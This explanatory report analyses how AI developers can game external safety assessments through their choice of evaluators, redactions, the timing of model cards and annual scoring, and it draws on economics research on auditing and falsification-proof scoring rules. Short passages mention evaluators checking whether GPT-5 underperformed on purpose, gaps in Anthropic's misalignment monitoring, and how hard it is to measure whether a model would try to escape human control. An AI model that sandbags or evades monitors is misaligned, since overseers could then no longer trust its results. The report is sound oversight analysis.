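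An outside evaluator can ask the developer about these choices. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, did so before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. The review gave METR some evidence besides OpenAI's word, but the checklist still depended on OpenAI answering truthfully.

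### Honest raters can still produce inflated ratings

Developers can choose among evaluators as well as among scores. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a similar choice, in which a company that wants to sell a financial asset can get ratings from several agencies and publish only the best. Each agency is honest and right on average. The agencies mostly agree about simple assets, so the company gains little by shopping around, but their ratings of complex assets are further apart, which makes the best one more inflated. Investors in the model don't correct for this. As with repeated tests, the best of three honest ratings is 0.85σ too high on average, and complexity makes σ larger. By this reasoning, shopping for evaluators should help developers most where experts disagree most, as they do about many of the risks from advanced AI.

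Evaluators may also adjust their findings to please whoever hires them. The best evidence of this is a two-year field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to send the state regulator an annual report from a private auditor. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported bad news could lose a customer. The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of similar size. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made several changes:

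- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollution sources again.
- In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did, so auditors were wrongly passing at least 52% of all plants. The auditors' readings bunched strongly just under the limit, while the real readings were spread widely on both sides of it. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just under the limit, because it looks more believable there than a very low reading would.

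Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met the limit when it didn't. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The old system's false reports therefore can't be due only to incompetence or bad equipment.

Plants under the new system also reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. This is the most valuable result for designing safety audits, because reports could have become more accurate without pollution falling. The reduction probably depended on the regulator, which could punish plants and tended to focus on extreme violations.

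The experiment's main weakness is that it introduced most of the changes together, so it can't show how well random assignment would have worked without central payment, or whether back-checks alone would have been enough.

### Who selects, who pays and who may publish

AI developers mostly pick their own evaluators, much as in Gujarat's old system. The European Union's Code of Practice asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and to give those evaluators enough access, information and time. But the signatory chooses the evaluators, and it can skip the independent assessment if it shows that the model is as safe as one already assessed or if it can't find an evaluator after a reasonable effort.

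The Future of Life Institute changed its 2026 survey to find out more about these relationships. Questions 17 and 18 ask each company about its financial and governance ties to every outside evaluator, and whether the evaluator depends on the company commercially. The companies report these ties themselves. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one.

Company documents and survey answers that the Future of Life Institute compiled in late 2025 show how much the terms of outside testing varied:

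| Developer and model | Evaluators | Deepest access | Longest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Pre-release versions | Not stated | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named, including METR and two government bodies | No filters or refusal training | 2 to 3 weeks | Approval needed for pre-release work; free for tests of the released model |
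| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Google's own experts wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | No filters or refusal training | Over 5 weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state academy | No filters or refusal training | Not stated | Free after release |

For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of outside testing of this kind.

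Google DeepMind said it paid its evaluators for their time. Payment alone doesn't make an evaluator dishonest, and an unpaid one may have to do less work. The Gujarat auditors still got paid under the new system, but the plants no longer controlled their fees. An unpaid evaluator can still depend on a developer for an invitation to test the next model.

Control over publication may matter more than pay. OpenAI had the final say over which excerpts from outside evaluations appeared in its system cards. It did check the facts with the evaluators, and METR published its full report on GPT-5. At Google DeepMind, outside testers gave the company their data and analyses, and company staff then judged how serious the problems were. Readers of such a report can't tell whether the testers would have reached the same conclusions. When the testers are anonymous, readers also can't check their expertise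 or their ties to the company.

Anthropic offered one evaluator, METR, much better terms in October 2026. Six METR employees got desks at the company and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what they cover. The METR employees still can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

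Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But it still decides each evaluator's terms. It plans three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. That could be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy the company.

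Before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since METR's staff may also work with Anthropic's competitors. But information can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging the risk.

### What METR could learn from Anthropic's risk reports

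METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside reader can establish under different terms. Some were critical. In May, for example, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the company's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research.

The October review covered the part of the August risk report about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers began before the October agreement and didn't have the access that agreement provides. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and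 didn't change their conclusions.

Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

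The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and after seeing them the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what its monitoring misses could help an attacker. Even so, someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured, and without the review they wouldn't have known it.

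Jurkovic and colleagues could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence and whether the public version fairly represented the internal one, but they had nothing to compare the internal version with, so they couldn't tell whether it was complete. If Anthropic's staff had left out an embarrassing test, the reviewers would probably have missed it.

The veto also lets a developer choose which reviews readers see, so a string of favourable ones would mean little. A critical review is more informative, and the October one is decent evidence that Anthropic wasn't using its veto to suppress criticism.

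METR had much more access for a review published in November, including interviews with Anthropic's researchers and scores for unreleased models. The review again covered the automation of AI research. This time, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to the findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

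The extra access let METR question whether the models had crossed a threshold, which outsiders can rarely do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists its threshold for automated AI research as updated since the previous report, which makes an outside opinion more useful.

But readers couldn't fully check METR's reasoning. In a longer report published alongside the review, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the missing parts included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, saying the details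 were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own research, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

That defence is plausible, and the redactions don't seem to have protected Anthropic's image much, since METR still published an unwelcome conclusion. But readers still can't check the redacted evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement if METR is more independent.

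More access wouldn't solve every problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" AI safety. Cotra writes that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. The Gujarat back-checkers could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the two readings, but METR's researchers often have to decide whether an argument is convincing, and two honest experts with the same access could disagree.

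METR also can't review a company that doesn't give it access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR said that, apart from cases noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That statement doesn't cover companies that stayed out of the pilot, because the pilot produced no findings about them.

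## Choosing when to publish

A developer can benefit from the timing of a safety report even if every word in it is true. It has four main ways to do this:

- releasing a model first and publishing the report later, once reporters and customers have formed their opinions
- labelling a release "experimental", or saying that the model isn't at the frontier, so that a promise to publish doesn't yet apply
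- changing documents just before an assessment or a legal deadline
- waiting for a later round that is likely to be more favourable.

All of these can also happen innocently. Tests overrun, for example, and some releases really are trials.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised several times to publish safety information about its models. At the White House in 2023, it agreed to report on all significant public releases of models more powerful than the industry's best, and to include dangerous-capability tests where it could do so responsibly. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

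In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, describe most of what followed:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental" and says it beats rivals by "meaningful margins" |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
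| 3 April | A Google product head says the card will come with the full launch |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short card with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with the results of specific tests |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | Sixty UK lawmakers accuse Google of breaking its Seoul commitments |

Google gave the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Yet days later, the product head, Tulsee Doshi, said that experimental releases let Google try out a model in a limited way and improve it before the full launch.

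The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company's policy is to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after making the family generally available. However, Google also decides when a model counts as generally available, so it can delay the report by keeping the model in preview. Google also changed the March model's label from "Preview" in the first version of the card to "Experimental (03-25)" in the May version. It said it did this to distinguish the model from a newer version, which is a good reason.

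*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two possible explanations for the delay from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until the full release. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

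The May card makes the first explanation at least possible. Google tests for the most dangerous capabilities at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability. It sets its early warnings low enough that, if a model doesn't trigger one, the next models shouldn't become dangerous before the next round of tests. After seeing the results for Gemini 2.0, Google was confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a danger threshold. So Google could have released the new model before finishing these tests without necessarily breaking its own framework. Its statement of 2 April mentioned development and "assurance" evaluations, but not the dangerous-capability tests. That omission is only weak evidence, since press statements leave out a lot.

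People had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for about a month before Google published detailed test results. The results showed that the model had triggered an early warning for helping with cyberattacks, though it hadn't reached the danger threshold. Google said it would test models more often and speed up its safeguards.

In a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, the UK lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, set a fixed timetable for safety reports, and name its outside testers and give the dates of their work. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", the government's AI Security Institute. But it told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model on 25 March, so the institute's findings couldn't have affected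 the decision to release it.

Whether Google broke a promise is less clear than the letter suggests. The Seoul commitment to "publicly report" a model's capabilities sets no deadline, at least in the wording the press quoted. It also lets companies withhold sensitive details and share them with their home government, which for Google is the US government. The White House pledge sets no deadline either. Still, a promise to report on new releases isn't worth much if the report can come at any time afterwards.

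The delay is consistent with gaming, because it kept safety results out of launch coverage, but the company may also have been in a hurry. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on AI companies to be first had grown.

### When a model isn't "new" or "frontier"

OpenAI also published late. It released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. In April, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wouldn't get a safety report because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which came out at about the same time with a safety report, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

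That argument fits the White House pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the industry's best. But GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model that OpenAI had found to pose some risks, though not enough to prevent its release. Kahn and Nolan point out that, without a report, nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 posed enough risk to prevent its release. If a duty to report covers only the most powerful model, a developer that already has a more powerful one can release a strong model without a report.

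A developer can also describe a more capable system as an old model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When Google was asked whether it had published new evaluations, it said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

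Google's description could well be accurate, since a model can do much better on hard problems when it has more time to think. But the extra ability would help a criminal whether it came from new training or from longer thinking. A rule based on what the system can do would be harder to avoid than one based on which model it uses.

### Three Grok releases

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no model card, and didn't answer Fortune's question about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered whether the results would have called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but the question was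 a good one. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4 got 55% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with a human baseline of 22%.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says that the company last updated it on 20 August, over a month after the release. Yet on 29 August, TIME wrote that xAI still hadn't published any safety report for the model. TIME may have missed the card, or xAI may have posted it later than its date. Either way, the date on a document doesn't prove when the public could first read it, so anyone measuring these delays needs an archived copy of the page.

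A model card published late can also describe a better product than the one people first used. Soon after its launch, Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering political questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this. A developer that writes its card after a fix like this can report good results and leave out the original fault without saying anything false. There is no evidence that xAI delayed its card for this reason.

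The card for Grok 4.20 is dated 7 April 2026 and says the model was already available to the public. Unless there was an earlier version of the card, businesses had been building on the model without knowing about one of its weaknesses. In xAI's own tests, when the instructions a business can give the model encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated 32% of the time, twice as often as Grok 4.

The most recent case has clearer dates. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reports that the launch included no model card or safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, so SpaceXAI had a commercial reason to launch when it did, whether or not the card was ready.

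Six days is a much shorter delay than Grok 4's, and the new card is much longer than the one for Grok 4.20. SpaceXAI may simply be getting better at publishing model cards. The card also came out around mid-July, when the company planned to offer the model in the European Union (Quartz, 2026). That could be a coincidence, or European requirements could have helped get the card finished.

### What the law says about timing

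California's SB 53 now sets a deadline that the voluntary promises lacked. Every developer it covers must publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins. The duty applies to any new or "substantially modified" frontier model, as the National Law Review explains.

Under such a rule, a card published 22 days after the release, as Google's was, would be late. Calling the release "experimental" would help the developer only if the law's definition of deployment excluded public trials. A developer in Google's position with Deep Think would have to argue about whether a change was substantial, which is still a matter of judgement.

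Grok 4.5's six-day gap would break the law if SpaceXAI trained the model with enough computing power for the law to cover it and hadn't published the required information elsewhere on its website by the launch. To check both conditions, an investigator would need SpaceXAI's training records and a copy of its website from 8 July.

The law's maximum fine of $1 million may not deter late publication either. Even a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so holding back a model for a week while a competitor launches could easily cost more than the fine.

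Under Europe's Code of Practice, the AI Office sees a model report before release. In Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, a policy expert at the think tank Pour Demain complained that developers only have to publish reports after deployment. The expert also found it "underwhelming" that companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks, with some parts removed. A regulator that reads the full report in advance can catch a dangerous omission, but outside researchers can't help until the developer publishes something.

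All these deadlines depend on when a model is released, but it can do harm before then. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A system card published on launch day can therefore reach the public on time even though the company's own staff and computer systems have already been exposed to the model.

### Scoring one day or the whole year

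If an assessor scores a developer on a date known in advance, the developer needs to look good only on that date. Suppose a safety practice, such as having people check a model's riskiest actions, adds 20 points to a score out of 100. A developer that follows the practice for one month of the year, including the day of the assessment, gets all 20 points. If the assessor instead averages the score over the year, the developer gets about 1.7 points (20/12).

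| How long the developer keeps up the practice | Months it pays for | Points from a one-day score | Points from a yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month of the assessment | 1 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Six months, including the assessment | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| All year | 12 | 20 | 20 |

The one-day score gives a developer all the points for the first month of work and none for the other eleven, while the average gives 1.7 points for each month. A developer 10 points short of a better band can reach it with one month's work under the one-day score, but needs six months under the average.

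Bank regulators have faced the same problem. International rules sort the world's most important banks into buckets by scores based largely on year-end figures, and banks in higher buckets must hold more capital. A bank just above a threshold can therefore save money by briefly shrinking its business in December.

Averaging has a drawback too, because it rewards real improvements slowly. A developer that permanently adopts the practice one month before the assessment also gets only 1.7 points that year, and gets the full 20 a year later. At the first assessment, the assessor can't yet tell it apart from a developer that plans to stop the next day.

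Averaging also works better for practices than for documents. A developer has to keep paying people to monitor a model, but it can leave a safety framework on its website for almost nothing. A more useful measure for a system card is how long people used the model without one. Google published detailed test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro after 34 days. That is about a fifth of a model's time as the company's best if the company replaces its best model every six months, and more than half if it does so every two months. An assessor who only checked whether the card existed in July would have missed the delay.

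### The calendar of the AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* mostly assesses what exists when evidence collection ends. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute sent out its survey on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so companies knew for 44 days that an assessment was under way. The index comes out twice a year, and 35 of its 37 indicators came from the previous edition. The institute keeps the indicators largely stable so that it can track companies over time, but this also lets companies know what to prepare.

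None of the index's 37 indicators specifically measures how soon a safety report follows a release, though reviewers could mark a company down for lateness under another heading, such as its record on the Seoul commitments. Grok 4.5 came out five weeks after the index's evidence cutoff, and its card was public long before the next round. The six-day gap between the release and the card won't affect any edition of the index unless a reviewer goes back and compares the dates.

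The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and Europe approached.

The timing fits gaming, because a developer that wants to impress a regulator should polish its documents just before the regulator reads them. It fits ordinary compliance equally well, since companies usually finish required documents shortly before they are due. It would also fit if the laws were working as intended and the deadlines forced companies to make decisions they had been putting off. All three explanations predict longer documents in the same few months, so the pattern isn't evidence for one over the others.

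Comparing companies that faced a deadline with companies that didn't gives mixed evidence about the laws' effect. Of the nine companies in the index, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no published framework. The first three are Chinese, which suggests that American and European law matters, but Mistral is French. The other five companies had frameworks before these deadlines, so the laws can explain at most why they revised them.

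What companies do after the grades come out would be better evidence. If a developer announces a new review committee in May and the committee is still blocking risky releases the following spring, the deadline was probably useful. If the committee stops meeting once the grades are out, the developer probably created it for show.

A change just before a release is easier to interpret when it relaxes a rule that the release would have triggered, as Anthropic's change to its security standard did shortly before Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, which removed persuasion as a risk category, came in the same week as o3 and o4-mini. Kahn and Nolan report that some experts praised OpenAI for making its release policy clearer, while others found the changes alarming. A developer has to settle its rules before it applies them to a new model, so revisions will often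 come just before releases even if nobody is gaming anything.

### Waiting for a better round

It is hard to tell whether a developer is deliberately waiting to publish or just isn't ready. Researchers have had more success detecting deliberate waiting among families applying for daycare places in Tokyo. Kuno (2025), in *Strategic Waiting in Centralized Matching*, studied applications in Bunkyo, a municipality where over a quarter of the families who applied for places for babies in 2019 didn't get one.

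Parents in Bunkyo list up to five centres in order of preference. Each family has a priority score, typically about 26, and families with higher scores choose first. A family that gets no place can apply again the next year with two extra points, one for having been on the waiting list and one for using a non-accredited centre in the meantime. The extra points are meant as compensation, but they also give some families a reason to want their first application to fail.

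Kuno illustrates this with two centres. A year at the popular one is worth 7 to the family and a year at the other is worth 2. In the first round, the family has a 10% chance at the popular centre and a 50% chance at the other. If it gets neither, its chances in the second round rise to 50% and 90%, which makes the second round worth 4.4 on average.

A family that lists both centres has a 10% chance of the popular one, a 45% chance of the other and a 45% chance of neither. If children keep the places they get, this is worth

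- 0.1 × 7 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.6 in the first year
- 0.1 × 7 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 4.4 = 3.58 in the second year.

The total is 5.18. If the family lists only the popular centre, the first year is worth 0.7, but the second is worth 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.66, for a total of 5.36. The family does slightly better by leaving out the centre that would probably have taken its child.

In the real data, 30.0% of families left out safe options when they first applied. Many of them may have disliked those centres, so this figure doesn't show how many were being strategic. Kuno therefore looked at which families could gain from the extra points. The points don't help a family that would get its first choice anyway, or one whose score would be too low even with them. Families that the points could help were 8.1 percentage points more likely to leave out safe options, which is much better evidence of strategy.

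Waiting also affected other families. In a simulation without the extra points, families who first applied for a baby's place were 34.1% worse off, and those who first applied when the child was one were 29.0% better off. The extra points mainly moved places from late applicants to early ones. Kuno also cites research in which building more public housing didn't shorten waiting times, because households put off applying.

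An AI developer could release a risky model just after an index stops collecting evidence, which would postpone any damage to its grade for about six months. But the leading companies release models so often that some will come out just after a cut-off by chance. DeepSeek, for example, released its V4 model after the Future of Life Institute had chosen which companies to grade, but the institute included DeepSeek anyway.

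A company can also skip part of a round. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey, the first one it had missed. It may have expected a bad grade whatever it wrote. It also went through a takeover by SpaceX in February and a stock market listing in June, so its staff may have been too busy to answer.

AI developers have less to gain from waiting than the families in Bunkyo. The index gives no extra points to a company that held back last time. It also grades companies against absolute standards, so having weaker competitors in a round doesn't raise a company's grade. A developer gains from waiting only if it expects to have better evidence later, or if it wants to keep a bad result out of the news for a few months.

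## Scoring rules and audits that leave less to gain

An assessor can ensure that developers gain less from gaming by changing how the reward depends on the score, or by making falsification harder, mainly through audits. Both methods have drawbacks, some of which affect honest developers.

### Raising the bar, or replacing it with a ramp

In the earlier pass-mark example, each party's worth equals its natural score, which lies between −1 and 1, and a party that falsifies its score loses an amount equal to the change in the score. A pass mark of 0 leaves the assessor with no surplus, compared with 0.25 if everyone were honest.

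The assessor could raise the pass mark to 1, the top of the scale. To reach it, a party at 0.3 would lose 0.7 and a party at −0.3 would lose 1.3. The prize is worth 1, so only the parties above 0 make the move, and the surplus returns to 0.25. But now the deserving parties have to falsify. They move 0.5 on average and make up half the population, so they waste 0.25, which is half the value of their prizes.

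The assessor could instead remove the jump in the reward. No party gains by falsifying if, for every pair of scores s and t,

a(t) − a(s) ≤ c(t|s).

A rule that meets this condition is falsification-proof. Since the cost here is t − s, the chance of a prize can rise by at most 1 for each point on the scale, so going from 0 to 1 takes at least a full point.

Pairing each party at −x with the party at x shows where the climb should go. Their worths cancel out, so the assessor gains only by giving the party at x a better chance than the one at −x. The condition limits the difference between their chances to 2x. A ramp that rises from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at 0.5 reaches that limit for every pair until the difference is 1, the maximum, so no other falsification-proof rule can do better.

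| Rule | Surplus | Waste | Parties' total benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at 0, if everyone were honest | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pass mark at 0, with falsification | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Pass mark at 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ramp from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.229 | 0 | 0.50 |

Compared with a pass mark at 1, the ramp lowers the assessor's surplus by 0.021 and reduces the parties' waste by 0.25. The ramp is better if a unit of waste matters at least a twelfth as much as a unit of surplus. It still produces some wrong results, since a party at −0.2 wins 30% of the time and a party at 0.2 loses 30% of the time.

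The ramp also works better when falsification costs less. If the cost halves, it becomes worthwhile for every party to falsify its way to a pass mark of 1, and the surplus is 0 again. The ramp has to be half as steep, running from −1 to 1, but it still yields a surplus of 0.167. The shallower ramp raises the chance of passing for low scorers (from 0 to 12.5% for a party at −0.75) and lowers it for high scorers (from 100% to 87.5% for a party at 0.75).

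A regulator is unlikely to decide by lottery which AI models to release, but it could make other decisions depend gradually on the evidence, such as how many customers may use a model at first or how often inspectors visit. A developer just short of a threshold would then lose a little instead of everything, and would have less reason to cheat.

### The shape of the cost

The best falsification-proof rule depends on whether each further step of falsification is harder or easier than the last. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that when each step is harder (decreasing returns), the best rule rises in a straight line wherever it rises. If the cost of falsification depends only on the distance moved, the slope of that line equals the cost per point of the first small step.

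When the effort of exaggerating grows with the square of the distance from the truth, the first small step takes almost no effort. Any reward for a higher score then makes a small exaggeration worthwhile, so the only falsification-proof rule is one that ignores the score. An assessor would do better to tolerate some inflation and, if everyone inflates by the same amount, subtract it. Rewording a safety framework probably follows this pattern, since the first few edits may take minutes.

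With increasing returns, the first step is the hardest, so the assessor can safely make the rule steep near the threshold. The best rule is then an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, steepens towards the threshold and levels off above it. If the cost in the example is the square root of the distance, a party at 0.1 gets a 72% chance of the prize, compared with 60% on the straight ramp, and a party at −0.1 gets 28% instead of 40%. The surplus is 0.2375, close to the 0.25 that an assessor could get if everyone were honest.

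Perez-Richet and Skreta also calculate, for increasing returns, how much surplus the assessor gives up by using a falsification-proof rule. The rule that maximises surplus makes some deserving parties falsify, much as the pass mark at 1 does. Switching to the best falsification-proof rule leaves no party worse off and some better off. In one example, the switch reduces the surplus by 6.25% and raises the parties' total benefit by 144%. In another, where returns increase more strongly, the figures are 4.4% and 209%. Both examples assume the level of gaming ability at which the parties gain most, so the trade-off is usually less favourable.

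The paper gives a sufficient condition for a policy that induces honesty to be the best overall. This condition is easier to meet if falsification is costly, if the score is a weak guide to worth, or if the assessor cares a lot about the parties' costs or about wider harm such as lost trust. In the example with costs equal to distance, the condition holds if the assessor counts a unit of falsification costs as heavily as a unit of surplus.

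Perez-Richet and Skreta's *Online Appendix* (2026) shows that when falsification costs differ between parties and the assessor can't tell whose are low, a falsification-proof rule has to deter the party with the lowest costs. If even a few parties can falsify at half the usual cost, the assessor has to apply the flatter ramp to everyone, and the surplus falls from 0.229 to 0.167.

### Reacting less than the evidence justifies

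An assessor that accepts some gaming can still discourage it by putting less weight on the score. Frankel and Kartik show how much less, using the model in which a presented score is the natural score plus b times gaming ability. Here b is the weight the assessor gives to presented scores when estimating natural ones.

Suppose that natural scores and gaming ability are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, and that the assessor corrects for the average amount of inflation. Its average squared error is then

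(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The term (1 − b)² comes from giving too little weight to real differences, and the term b⁴ comes from gaming. The b⁴ term grows quickly because a higher weight both encourages gaming and makes the assessor rely more on the results.

A naive assessor starts with a weight of 1. Its error is then 1, no better than if it had ignored the scores. It finds from the new data that the best weight for scores this unreliable is 0.5. Parties respond by gaming less, which makes the scores more reliable, so the assessor raises the weight to 0.8. Parties then game more, and it lowers the weight to 0.61. After further adjustments, the weight settles at about 0.68, where the error is 0.318.

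The assessor does better if it commits to a weight of about 0.59, which gives an error of 0.289. A weight of 0.68 already makes the best use of the scores the assessor receives, so lowering it slightly would barely increase the error if the scores stayed the same. But the lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more accurate. The parties also spend about a quarter less on gaming.

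This commitment is hard to keep because, once the parties have responded to a weight of 0.59, the data would justify a weight of 0.74. An assessor that switched without warning would cut its error to 0.258, but this would work only once. If the parties expected the switch, they would game more, and the error would rise to about 0.37.

An assessor that publishes fixed weights in advance, as SaferAI does, can more easily resist the temptation to give a persuasive document full credit. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* choose their own weights. They can discount an obviously padded document, but they can't credibly promise to give a persuasive one less credit than it seems to deserve.

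The assessor should under-react to scores only to a limited extent. Frankel and Kartik find that when natural scores and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight to commit to is always at least about 79% of the weight the assessor would otherwise settle on, however easy gaming is. If some of the effort put into raising scores also makes models safer, the assessor should react more strongly.

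### Several features and one total

A safety grade combines many features, and some are easier to game than others. Ball asks how an assessor should weight them when someone else, such as an investor, uses the grade to make a decision.

If investors can see every feature, they will choose their own weights once they see the features, and developers will game the features to suit those weights. The assessor can prevent this by showing only the total score. It can then discourage gaming by giving some features less weight than the data would justify, and give others more so that the total is still right on average.

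A scoring rule should underweight a feature more if parties vary widely in their ability to game it. It should also underweight a feature more if the feature is a more accurate guide to quality, because an accurate feature still gets a large weight, which makes it attractive to game.

Ball's example has two equally accurate features. Suppose gaming ability varies twice as much on feature B as on feature A. If nobody games either feature, the error is 0.333.

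| Arrangement | Weight on A | Weight on B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader sees both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
| The reader sees only the total | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3765 |
| The assessor can also bind the reader's decision | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

Hiding the features undoes only about 1% of the damage from gaming in this example. For a safety grade, that benefit is too small to justify preventing outsiders from seeing whether a company lost marks for its tests or its whistleblowing policy. The advice about weights is more useful. Writing skill and willingness to exaggerate probably vary a lot between companies, so a rubric should give less weight to a company's own prose and more to measurements the company can't easily influence.

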